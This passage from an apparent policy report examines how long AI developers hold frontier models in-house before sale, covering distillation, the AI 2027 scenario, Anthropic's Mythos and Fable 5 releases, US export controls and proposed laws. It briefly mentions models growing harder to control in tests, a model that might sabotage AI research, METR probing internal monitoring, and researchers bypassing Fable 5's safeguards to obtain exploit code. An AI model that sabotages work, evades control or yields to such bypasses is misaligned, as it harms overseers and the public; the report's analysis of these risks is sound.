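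A shortage of computing power would thus explain high prices and usage limits better than it would explain a refusal to sell anything. Sales also pay for more chips, if there are any to buy. A company might still refuse to sell if the race were so short that next year's chips would arrive too late to matter. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander predicts that companies in the middle of an intelligence explosion probably won't release many new models, because they would rather spend the resources on speeding it up.

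Six transcripts discuss security, including the risk of copying by distillation, which means training a cheaper model on a stronger one's outputs. Any customer can collect outputs, but a seller can limit each customer's use, look for suspicious patterns and hide the model's intermediate reasoning. Releasing better models quickly also helps. If a copy takes four months to make and the seller releases a better model every two, the copy is always out of date. Frequent releases protect a SAR less, because even a slightly worse copy could start improving itself.

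Keeping a model in-house doesn't make it safe from copying either. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) warns that foreign governments have more reason to steal an unreleased model than one already on sale. In the *AI 2027* scenario, Chinese spies steal a model that OpenBrain never sold.

By late 2026, some people inside the companies had a more direct reason to withhold new models, because they feared the models were too unsafe. Mills (2026) reported these fears for Axios in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drawing on more than two dozen sources. According to the summary in Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), the models outperform every released model in mathematics, science and AI research but have become harder to control in tests. The options under discussion included keeping future frontier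 models inside the labs and halting the training of more advanced ones. Neither company has adopted such a policy for its whole next generation of models. OpenAI had delayed GPT-6.1 Astra to meet its safety criteria, but it released GPT-6.2 Astra a week before the Axios story.

Anthropic replied that keeping a system inside the company doesn't eliminate the risk. This weakens the case for in-house use as the cautious option. A model that might sabotage its work would be especially dangerous as a researcher, because it would be helping to build the next model. A company worried enough about sabotage would neither sell the system nor use it.

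### Reasons to sell it

The most common argument for release was financial, and it also appeared in ten transcripts. A startup founder among the participants said that AI labs "need to raise another $20 billion every year" and have to show investors growing revenue. Big Technology expects that withholding the latest models would destroy companies' income from selling API access, a serious worry for a company about to go public.

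This is a strong reason to sell something, but not necessarily the best model. Customers can't compare a product with one they have never seen, so they judge it against what rivals offer. Some companies could also do without the income for a while. Several participants pointed out that a lab inside a large technology company may have more freedom to hold models back. Stix and colleagues mention Safe Superintelligence, a company whose only planned product is a safe superintelligence, which suggests it will release nothing before then.

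Rivals' launches add to the pressure to release. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists flagship releases by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI within ten days of each other, and Anthropic's new model cost 20% less than its predecessor. A company that released nothing in such a month could expect to lose customers.

But when one company launches a model, its competitors only have to match that model. A company six months ahead can do so with an older model and keep its best one private. The pressure to release the best model is therefore strongest when companies are nearly level, which is also when they gain least by withholding it. Both reasons for selling the best model weaken if one company pulls far ahead, and automated research is one of the likelier ways for that to happen. The companies could also all hold back together, but that arrangement would collapse once one of them decided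 it needed the customers.

Government pressure, which comes up in seven transcripts, is the weakest of the arguments for public release. One participant thought that if a company hoarded such a system, "the FBI would raid them". Others expected transparency rules, evaluations and compulsory access for government agencies. None of these would put the system on sale, and a government that learned of a SAR might well prefer to keep it secret.

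Perhaps the most durable reason to offer these systems to the public is that an AI company knows very little about shipyards, insurance or dentistry, and would benefit from trading with people who do. Only four transcripts mention this reason, though a participant from one of the leading companies saw "vast incentives" for such trade. A SAR wouldn't remove these incentives, because it would be expert only in AI research. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) might, though it would still lack the customers, licences and private records of the firms already in those industries.

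Big Technology suggests that a company with such a system could keep the model to itself and sell the software it builds. The public would then benefit from superhuman programming without being able to use the model directly. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has rejected hoarding the technology, saying, "I want to put that in everyone's hands." He may mean it, but he hasn't yet had to decide whether to release such a system.

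### Selling a weaker version

A company could respond to most of these pressures by selling a smaller or older model and keeping its best one. It would earn revenue and keep up with rivals' launches without giving outsiders access to the model that does its best research. One participant expected companies to distil their largest models into cheaper ones and sell only those, partly because the largest would be too expensive to serve profitably.

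*AI 2027* describes such a sequence in detail. The scenario splits into two endings in October 2027, and each of the last two rows comes from a different ending.

| OpenBrain's model | First used in-house | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-1 | late 2025 | Agent-1 in early 2026, and the cheaper Agent-1-mini in late 2026 |
| Agent-2 | January 2027 | nothing |
| Agent-3, a superhuman coder | March 2027 | Agent-3-mini in July 2027 |
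| Agent-4, a SAR | September 2027 | nothing |
| Agent-5 ("race" ending) | November 2027 | Agent-5 by mid-2028 |
| Safer-4 ("slowdown" ending) | April 2028 | a smaller version, still superhuman, in May 2028 |

OpenBrain makes two of these releases in response to rivals. It releases Agent-1 after other companies' public models catch up with its previous one, and Agent-3-mini after they launch systems close to what OpenBrain had in January. Agent-3-mini is less capable than Agent-3 but costs a tenth as much, and it is still better than OpenBrain's typical employee. OpenBrain says it is holding Agent-2 back because of the dangers, but it actually wants to concentrate on its own research. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, senior officials can talk to Agent-5 in December 2027, about half a year before the public can.

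The company never sells Agent-4, its first superhuman AI researcher, in either ending of the scenario. The first superhuman system the public gets is much stronger and arrives eight or nine months after Agent-4. Actual progress has been slower than the scenario's on most measures, so the order of events is more informative than the dates.

Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, expected a shorter delay when working on the numbers behind it. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates how far a company's internal systems would be ahead of its public ones when it first had a superhuman coder. The median estimate is 1.2 months, with an 80% range from about a week to six months. In the scenario, the public waits four months after Agent-3 is developed and then gets only Agent-3-mini, a weaker model.

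### How a steady delay could hide a growing gap

Companies have so far tended to hold models back for months, not years. Even if every model went on sale exactly three months after its developer started using it, the developer's lead over its customers would grow if AI sped up research, because more progress would happen in those three months.

The gap equals the release lag multiplied by the speed of progress. At the 1.7x speed-up that the AI Futures Project estimated for Anthropic, a three-month lag leaves customers behind by the equivalent of 5.1 months of progress at the old pace.

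*AI 2027* gives larger multipliers for later stages, but they apply only to algorithmic progress, meaning better methods of training and running AI. About half of ordinary progress comes from algorithms and the other half from more computing power, which keeps growing at its normal rate. The overall speed-up is therefore the average of the algorithmic multiplier and 1.

| Stage in the scenario | Speed of algorithmic progress | Speed of all progress | Gap created by a three-month lag |
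|---|---|---|---|
| No help from AI | 1x | 1x | 3 months |
| Early 2026 | 1.5x | 1.25x | 4 months |
| January 2027 | 3x | 2x | 6 months |
| March 2027 | 4x | 2.5x | 7.5 months |
| June 2027 | 10x | 5.5x | 16.5 months |
| September 2027 | 50x | 25.5x | more than 6 years |

The last row is probably too high, because in the scenario Agent-4 soon runs into the limits of its design, which would slow progress. But even the June figure shows customers going from three months behind to well over a year behind, while the number of months between first use and sale stays the same.

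To keep the gap at its original size, the company would have to cut its release lag to about 17 days in June and less than four days in September. Safety testing alone could take longer than that. It might make sense to skip releasing some models, since a better one would be ready before their tests were finished.

Customers might hardly notice the gap between the models on sale and the developer's newest ones, because they would still get each model three months late and the models would be improving faster than ever. The gap matters much more to a rival trying to catch up, or to a government whose experts can test only what is on sale. By the scenario's figures, the system those experts would be studying in September 2027 would be several years of ordinary progress behind the developer's newest one.

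## How long have companies held their strongest models back so far?

OpenAI and Anthropic have held back some of their most notable models for three to nine months before general release. Staff often use a model before the public knows it exists, so for several models the table gives only a date by which the company must have had it.

| Model | First internal use | Trusted access | General release | Wait | Stated reason |
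|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (OpenAI) | by February 2019 | – | November 2019, full version | about 9 months or more | possible misuse |
| First Claude (Anthropic) | around summer 2022 | – | March 2023 | about 6 months or more | safety testing, and fear of starting a race |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | about September 2022 | – | March 2023 | about 6 months | safety testing |
| o3 (OpenAI) | by December 2024 | – | April 2025 | about 4 months or more | safety testing |
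| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | 24 February 2026 | 7 April 2026 | none | – | skill at hacking |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | before June 2026 | 9 June 2026 (Mythos 5) | 9 June 2026 (Fable 5) | 15 weeks, counted from Mythos Preview | time to build safeguards |

GPT-4 is the best documented of the older cases. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) takes its six-month figure for GPT-4 from OpenAI's system card, the safety document a developer publishes with a model. The delays for GPT-2 and o3 are measured from their announcements, and the delay for the first Claude is measured from the end of training. The o3 dates come from Epoch AI, which lists the model's publication on 20 December 2024 and its sale through the API on 16 April 2025.

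Pistillo also lists Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as models that staff apparently used before customers could, but doesn't say for how long. Even a model's developer might struggle to give a single start date for internal use. Late in Opus 4.6's training, Anthropic gave its staff several unfinished versions, and more staff used the model over time. The wait is longer if counted from the first of these versions than from the one that became the product.

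Companies are also largely free to choose what they publish. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* points out that California's AI safety law SB 53 and the EU's code of practice both address internal use, but neither specifies which facts developers must make public.

This probably biases the sample toward long waits, so the usual wait is probably shorter than the ones in the table. A company has a reason to talk about a long wait, since the wait makes it look careful, but little reason to mention that a routine model spent three weeks in-house. In Epoch AI's data, most models have the same publication and release date because companies usually announce a model on the day they start selling it, so any earlier use by staff doesn't show up.

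The table also omits the longest waits, because it can't give a release lag for models that are still in-house or never go on sale. Google DeepMind published its AI Co-Mathematician in May 2026, for example, but Epoch AI listed it as unreleased. The table covers only two companies and includes no Google models.

Lifland and Jurkovic's median estimate of a 1.2-month gap for the first superhuman coder looks short compared with these cases, but they were estimating the usual gap, and the table is a poor guide to that.

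### Claude Mythos

Anthropic saw early in the training of Claude Mythos Preview that the model would probably be very capable. For the first time, it held a 24-hour alignment review before wide internal use, to check that the model wouldn't damage the company's systems. The model passed, and staff got an early version on 24 February 2026, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview. The review didn't catch everything, and Anthropic found problems in its safety processes after staff had started using the model.

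Outsiders first learned of Mythos about a month later, from a leak that Mowshowitz's *AI #162* described at the time. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, six weeks after its staff first used it, and said it would not sell the model to the public. Instead it offered trusted access through Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that maintain important software. Big Technology's *Anthropic's Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI's Spud Next?* reported roughly 50 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase. They could use the model only for cybersecurity.

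Anthropic said it held Mythos back because the model could, without human help, find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about) in major operating systems and web browsers. Defenders can use that skill to repair software and attackers can use it to break in, so Anthropic gave defenders a head start. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rulebook for dangerous models, did not require this. R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* suggests that a shortage of computing power also played a part.

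In *Claude Mythos*, Mowshowitz could name only one earlier model that was similarly withheld at first, GPT-2, which turned out to be harmless. OpenAI held GPT-2 back over a general worry about what machine-written text might do, while Anthropic held its model back over a specific capability it had already tested.

OpenAI soon limited access in a similar way. Mowshowitz reported in *AI #164* that by mid-April the company had given selected customers a security model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, and a life-sciences model, GPT-Rosalind. However, according to Tech Trenches, an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it.

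Anthropic kept selling weaker models in the meantime, including Opus 4.7 from 16 April. The public got a model of the Mythos class on 9 June, as Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, confirmed. It was not Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the June release describes a new model in two configurations. Mythos 5 went to vetted partners, while Fable 5, with the same trained parameters and extra safeguards, went on general sale. (The US government soon forced Anthropic to withdraw both for a time, as Mowshowitz, in *AI #173*, recounts.)

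The main safeguards are classifiers that flag requests involving cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model by distillation, and the development of frontier AI. When a classifier flags a request in Anthropic's apps, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead and the app notifies the user. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, estimates that this happens on about 5% of ordinary queries. Customers also have to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days. Anthropic acknowledges that it put broad coverage ahead of precision, which means more false alarms, so that it could launch sooner.

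The wait depends on which abilities a customer wants. Counting from 24 February, vetted partners waited 42 days and the public waited 105 days for a model with roughly Mythos's general ability. Customers who want its hacking ability still can't get it unless Anthropic accepts them as partners. Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks because Opus 4.8 answers them. Anthropic made the same split in November with Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

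A company could release a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in the same way. Fable's filters already block work on pretraining pipelines, infrastructure for large training runs and AI chip design. If Anthropic applied the same filters to a SAR, anyone could rent the system, but few could use it for AI research, the one job at which it was superhuman.

### What the wait cost

Amodei later put the delay at four months. In October 2026, he said Anthropic had planned a wide release for February but needed the extra time to build protections, according to the Russian article *Anthropic отложила широкий доступ к Mythos на четыре месяца из-за рисков кибератак* (2026). He wrote in a post that month, quoted by Tech Trenches, that the company had likely given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

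Caution probably delayed the release by less than four months. Staff got the first early version on 24 February, so a February launch would have left at most four days between first internal use and general sale. If Anthropic would have spent six weeks preparing the model anyway, as it did before the partner release, then the decision to restrict Mythos delayed general sale by nine weeks, from 7 April to 9 June.

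Nine weeks is still a large part of a lead of several months. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 during that time, on 23 April. But Amodei's estimate includes no figure for lost revenue, and he has an interest in showing that Anthropic makes sacrifices for its principles. He claims in his November essay that the company has given up revenue or much of its lead "at many points". Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't.

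The wait also limits how long outsiders can test a model. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to several outside groups, including government organisations, which looked for dangers such as hacking, loss of control and help with weapons. If they started no earlier than Anthropic's own staff, they had at most six weeks before the partner release. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems, and found several new weaknesses. Six weeks is long enough for two such exercises in a row, compared with eight in GPT-4's six months.

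### Anthropic's measures of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced three measures, each of which delays a different stage between training and sale.

| Measure | What it delays | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Later pretraining (the first, largest part of training) for the next model | the model's existence | at least six weeks, from November to January |
| Waiting period | use of each new frontier model in capabilities research | 14 days |
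| Pause in general release | sale of new frontier models to the public | until Anthropic is better at flagging misuse |

According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Anthropic delayed training to protect the next model's parameters against theft and to improve its alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if this work wasn't good enough by January.

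Only the pause in general release directly makes customers wait longer for a finished model, and it has no end date. Similar work on safeguards took a few months for Mythos, but one case is weak evidence of how long this pause will last.

The 14-day rule covers only "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models", according to the commitment quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). Safety research is exempt. The quoted wording doesn't stop Anthropic from selling a model during the 14 days, so customers could in principle get one before the company's own capabilities researchers are allowed to use it.

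The three measures would shift the arrival of superhuman AI by very different amounts. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that the six-week training delay would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the six weeks, so most of the progress the next model needs still happens on time.

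Waiting periods have a larger effect because they recur with every new model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) extends the estimates to superintelligence, using the AI Futures Project's model of how AI progress speeds up.

| Waiting period, if kept throughout | Delay to a SAR | Delay to Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
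| 14 days (Anthropic's rule) | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days (the law Amodei wants) | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

Häggström supposes that six more generations of Claude follow once AI starts improving itself. If all research stopped for 14 days at each generation, the delay would total 84 days by this rough calculation. Gould and Bostock's figure is less than half that because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

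Both sets of estimates rest on the AI Futures Project's modelling, so they aren't independent evidence. In the figures for the longer wait, Lifland also assumes, generously, that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement.

Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" in comparison with the gap between leading US developers, which he says is rarely more than a few months. Anthropic could lose its place at the front by waiting six weeks, yet the wait could barely change when somebody builds a dangerous system. His description can therefore be consistent with an estimate of 2 to 3 days.

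Outsiders can't check most of this. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the training start. The blog accepts that the company moved something, because Anthropic's October filing for its stock market listing had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, and a false statement in such a document carries legal risk. No similar evidence supports the 14-day rule. Anthropic itself decides which research counts as safety work, and it hasn't promised to publish a log of which jobs used the new model.

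The pause in general release is easier to verify, because customers will notice if a new frontier model goes on sale. But they won't know how many finished models Anthropic is holding back, or for how long.

### How long one company can keep a capability off the market

Anthropic can withhold its models indefinitely, but other developers may reach the same capability and sell it. If its US rivals are a few months behind and don't withhold theirs, Anthropic's restraint keeps the capability off the market for only a few months.

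Open-weight models set a later but firmer limit on holding models back, because nobody can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on Epoch's capability index, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Individual comparisons vary a lot. The open-weight model Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored about 152 when it came out on 20 April 2026. Five months earlier, Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153. But the uncertainty range for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148 to 159, wider than the average gap Epoch AI was measuring.

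These lags are measured from one release to another, so they leave out the time a closed model spends in-house. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites a later Epoch AI figure of about seven months for Chinese models, many of which are open-weight. It adds two months, the writer's own guess, because US companies hold models back longer than Chinese ones do. Adding two months to Epoch AI's figures of four and seven months gives a lag of six to nine months from the time a capability first exists. Amodei similarly estimates that the US lead over China is rarely more than six to twelve months.

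If open-weight models lag Mythos by six to nine months, one would match its hacking skill between late August and late November 2026. Project Glasswing's partners would by then have had about four and a half to seven and a half months to repair their software. The lag could be shorter for hacking, because the averages cover general ability and ChinaTalk thinks Chinese companies have copied most successfully in coding, a closely related skill. Even when a US company hides a model's reasoning, customers can see much of what the model does and test the code it writes.

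Holding a model back also gives followers less to copy. ChinaTalk calls this copying "drafting", after cyclists who ride behind a leader to save energy. It includes distillation, buying older training data cheaply, and adopting methods that others have shown to work. The leading US companies have about 16 times as much computing power as their Chinese rivals, which by itself should give them a lead of around 13 months. Distillation seems to cut that lead by about half.

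A company that holds back its model alone can't stop followers from learning from leading models, because they can copy its rivals' models instead. If every leading US company waited, followers would have much less to copy. Based on ChinaTalk's and Epoch AI's figures, if the leading company refused to sell a new capability for a year, the outcome would depend mostly on which other companies also held back.

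| Who waits for a year | Who sells the capability first | When |
|---|---|---|
| The leading company alone | a US rival | after a few months |
| All leading US companies, with followers keeping up as well as they do now | an open-weight or Chinese developer | after 6 to 9 months |
| All leading US companies, with followers unable to copy | the US companies themselves | after 12 months |

The last case is an upper limit, since spies and published research would still help the followers. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that hiding its models' full reasoning has cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%, but it expects distillers to find ways around this.

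All of these lags date from years when the leading developers had similar capabilities. A company whose in-house SAR put it well ahead of its rivals could hold the capability back for much longer before anyone else had an equivalent to sell.

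## How can governments delay or limit a release?

A government can stop a developer from selling a model, and it can make every company in its territory wait at once. In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic's two strongest models off the market for 19 days and kept OpenAI's GPT-5.6 from ordinary customers for 13. It did this even though the United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute, as Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) explains.

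### Early access for the government

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for showing new models to the government early. Under the framework, developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners", and the government can help choose those partners.

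The order gives the government 30 days before trusted access begins, but sets no length for the trusted-access stage that precedes general release, so customers could wait much longer than 30 days. The government's 30 days may add no delay, however, because the developer can do its own testing at the same time. Anthropic's staff used Claude Mythos Preview for 42 days before any partner got it, so officials could have had their full 30 days in that period without delaying partners' access.

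An earlier draft of the executive order would have allowed a longer delay. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis, the May version allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14. If the government had taken all 90 days from the start of internal use, Mythos's partners would have waited until 25 May instead of 7 April.

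The framework applies to "covered frontier models", which the director of the National Security Agency designates using a classified test of hacking ability. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would probably qualify, because a system that good at writing software is likely to be good at breaking into it. An AI that outperformed every doctor might not qualify. The threshold isn't public, but developers can ask the government whether a model they are building meets it.

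### Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. That Friday, the Commerce Department ordered it to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not check its customers' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

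Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Officials first tried to persuade Anthropic to pause the release and turned to export controls when that failed, an administration official said in Axios' *Scoop: Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026).

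Anthropic argued that the finding was minor. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested could produce the same exploit, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026). If they are right, the government withdrew a model over something people could already do with competing models.

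The government restored some US organisations' access to Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 went back on sale the next day. The controls extended the public's wait for a Mythos-class model from 105 days to 127.

Customers also got a slightly different product, because Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but flags more harmless coding requests. The company promised the Commerce Department that it would look for security risks, coordinate on future models and report malicious activity. According to Baran (2026), the department reserved the right to bring the controls back if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed. The June order could therefore affect when later models are released.

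Export controls are an awkward way to delay or limit a release. The Atlantic Council's article points out that they normally restrict defined uses, such as developing a weapon, rather than cut off a service for a whole class of people. The order did not forbid sales to Americans, who lost access only because Anthropic couldn't verify users' nationality. Under a similar order, a company that could do so could keep selling to Americans, and only foreign customers would face the delay.

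The order also did not affect open-weight models. The Chinese company Z.ai released one, GLM-5.2, in mid-June while Fable 5 was off the market, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* (2026). US government evaluators later judged GLM-5.2 comparable to an American model about six months older. So the public still had access to capabilities close to the best ones, which the order withheld.

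### The request to OpenAI

Later in June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI began with about 20 partners (Quartz, 2026).

The government's request delayed GPT-5.6 for ordinary customers by 13 days, the clearest measurement of a government delay so far. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had planned an open launch for 26 June, and Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) confirms that it released the model to everyone on 9 July. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company didn't want such a process to become "the long-term default". It complied because it thought this was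 the surest way to release the model widely within weeks.

### Is this a licensing system?

Adam Conner, a policy analyst at the Center for American Progress, argued in the center's August report *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that the government already licenses AI models in practice. No single step creates a licensing system, he argued, but the administration now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. OpenAI agreed to a two-week wait after the government had punished Anthropic for refusing, so its consent is hard to call voluntary. In October, Conner noted in Lawfare that the administration still hadn't published its framework, so outsiders didn't know which models it covered (*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, 2026).

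The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for releasing a model. When journalists wrote that OpenAI had received a green light, a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted", according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). An article in Just Security argues that courts would quickly stop any permit system that had no basis in a statute.

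But the disclaimer covers only what that section of the order authorises. The Commerce Department kept its existing power to require export licences under other law and used it ten days later, after which Anthropic needed a licence to serve any foreigner. Conner is right about the practical effect, since a company planning a launch must now allow for an official objection whether or not it legally needs permission. The arrangement does give companies less protection than a licensing system would, because licence applicants can usually read the criteria and appeal against a refusal.

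The lack of published criteria also makes favouritism hard to detect. Conner worries that a president could hold up one company's model while letting a competitor release its own. *US Federal Government And Anthropic* (Harris and Cho, 2026) describes a separate dispute between the Defense Department and Anthropic over autonomous weapons and surveillance, which began months before the export controls. The timing doesn't show that the dispute caused the controls, but the public has no official explanation to check that suspicion against.

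The Atlantic Council's article proposes that officials make a written finding of broad, continuing harm before suspending a model, and that emergency orders expire after 30 days unless new evidence justifies renewal. The June controls lasted 18 days, so the time limit would not have helped Anthropic's customers. Requiring a written finding might have helped them, since Anthropic says the letter gave no specific details of the government's concern.

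The White House has since moved towards a lighter approach. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that six AI companies signed a one-page accord on 29 September promising audits, risk reviews and outside evaluation, and that the president called the accord "self-policing".

### Europe's record

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, has measured how often European customers get models later than Americans. Its paper *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026) covers 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026.

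| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Releases delayed or withheld | 11% | 7% |
| The same for Meta's releases | about 26% | about 15% |
| Delays to the top-ranked model of the day | one, of 71 days | none |

The researchers found 68 cases of delay or non-release and tentatively attributed 56 of them mainly to regulation. They attributed another nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or poor support for a language. The total seems to count a model twice if it was late in both places, since 11% and 7% of 375 are about 41 and 26, which add up to 67. The attributions rely on public sources, so they may overstate the role of regulation if companies preferred to blame it.

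Data protection law created most of the obstacles, especially where companies had trained on personal data. Models that handle images, sound or live video faced more obstacles than text models. GovAI found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had delayed any releases, but the Act's rules for general-purpose models applied during only the last ten months covered by the data.

The strongest models have mostly reached Europe on time. The one exception was Claude 3 Opus, which came to Anthropic's European web app 71 days late, though European developers could use it through the programming interface on the same day as Americans. In the first five months of 2026, the companies didn't delay or withhold any publicly released model.

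Judging by this record, European rules would delay a superhuman system very little once its developer had put it on sale in the United States. But the dataset measures delays relative to the US release, so it doesn't capture the effect of a rule that makes a company wait everywhere. It also ends before the EU gained its strongest powers. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the European Commission can now inspect general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

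A company with $20 billion in annual revenue would risk a fine of up to $600 million, which it might accept in order to launch a SAR before its rivals. It could not pay to avoid a market restriction, so that is the power that could change a European release date.

GovAI suggests that, for now, US national security concerns could be a greater barrier to Europeans' access than European regulation. The Fable 5 order delayed European customers' access by 19 days, while European regulation had caused no delays that year as of May.

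### How long the proposed laws would add

Dario Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) proposes that governments treat frontier models somewhat like aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test every model above a certain level of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block a dangerous model or reverse its release.

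Testing itself might add little delay. Government testers did their additional work on GPT-5.6 during a 13-day delay, and testers who start during training could finish before the planned launch. But a model that failed a test would stay off the market until the developer fixed the problem, which might not be possible. A SAR would be an obvious candidate for blocking, because automated research is one of the four risks and is what a SAR does best.

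The law that Amodei outlined in November would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The company could still sell the stronger model on the first day of the wait, so the law would delay only later models. Lifland estimates that it would delay a SAR by about two months.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would go furthest. Reason reported in November that it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, and pause the development of advanced AI. The bill has not become law. If it did, American companies might be unable to release superintelligence legally while the ban lasted.

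How a US ban affected the rest of the world would depend on other governments. If Chinese and open-weight developers carried on, the ban would delay superhuman AI until they could build it without American models to copy.

### Models that never go on sale

A company can obey an order not to sell a model and still use it internally. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* examined how three laws and one federal bill, as they stood in January 2026, treat models used this way.

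| Law or bill | What it means for a model used only in-house |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act | may apply, with an exemption for scientific research |
| California's SB 53 | confidential risk summaries every quarter, and incident reports within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | similar summaries, and incident reports within 72 hours |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (federal bill) | no enforcement unless the company releases the model |

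The two state laws give officials some information about internal use, but they don't require a company to wait before starting it. Companies must provide summaries but not the underlying test data, and nobody independently checks the summaries.

European law is less settled, and Pistillo calls the AI Act's application to internal deployment an open question. The Act covers systems that a company puts into service for its "own use", which suggests that it applies to internal deployment. But it exempts AI developed and used solely for scientific research and development, as well as research and testing done before a product reaches the market. A SAR might have a better claim to the scientific research exemption than a less dangerous system. A company might argue that its SAR was exempt if it used it only for AI research, but not if it also used it to answer customers' emails.

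Suppose a company's SAR fails a mandatory test and the government orders the company not to sell it for three months. If the order covers only release, the company can spend those months running the system on its own research. It loses revenue, but it has more chips for research and its rivals can't rent the SAR. By the end, the company may have a much better system that nobody outside has tested. The order would protect the public from misuse by customers, but it would also lengthen the period in which only the developer has a superhuman researcher.

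Of the measures the US government has already used, the June export controls came closest to restricting internal use. They barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using the model, though its American employees could have continued. Amodei's 60-to-90-day wait would apply to all staff, but only to using a model to build the next one. The law he outlined in November would also let the government block risky training. The superintelligence ban would make the system itself illegal, wherever the company ran it.

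Rules of this kind are much harder to enforce than a ban on sales, because outsiders can't see what a company runs in its own data centre. The federal risk-evaluation bill would let regulators demand code, data and model weights, but they would first have to know which company to ask. Nuclear regulators deal with a similar problem by stationing inspectors at the plants. Amodei's November outline includes evaluators inside the AI companies, and his waiting period would probably need them.

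## How long did earlier general-purpose technologies take to spread?

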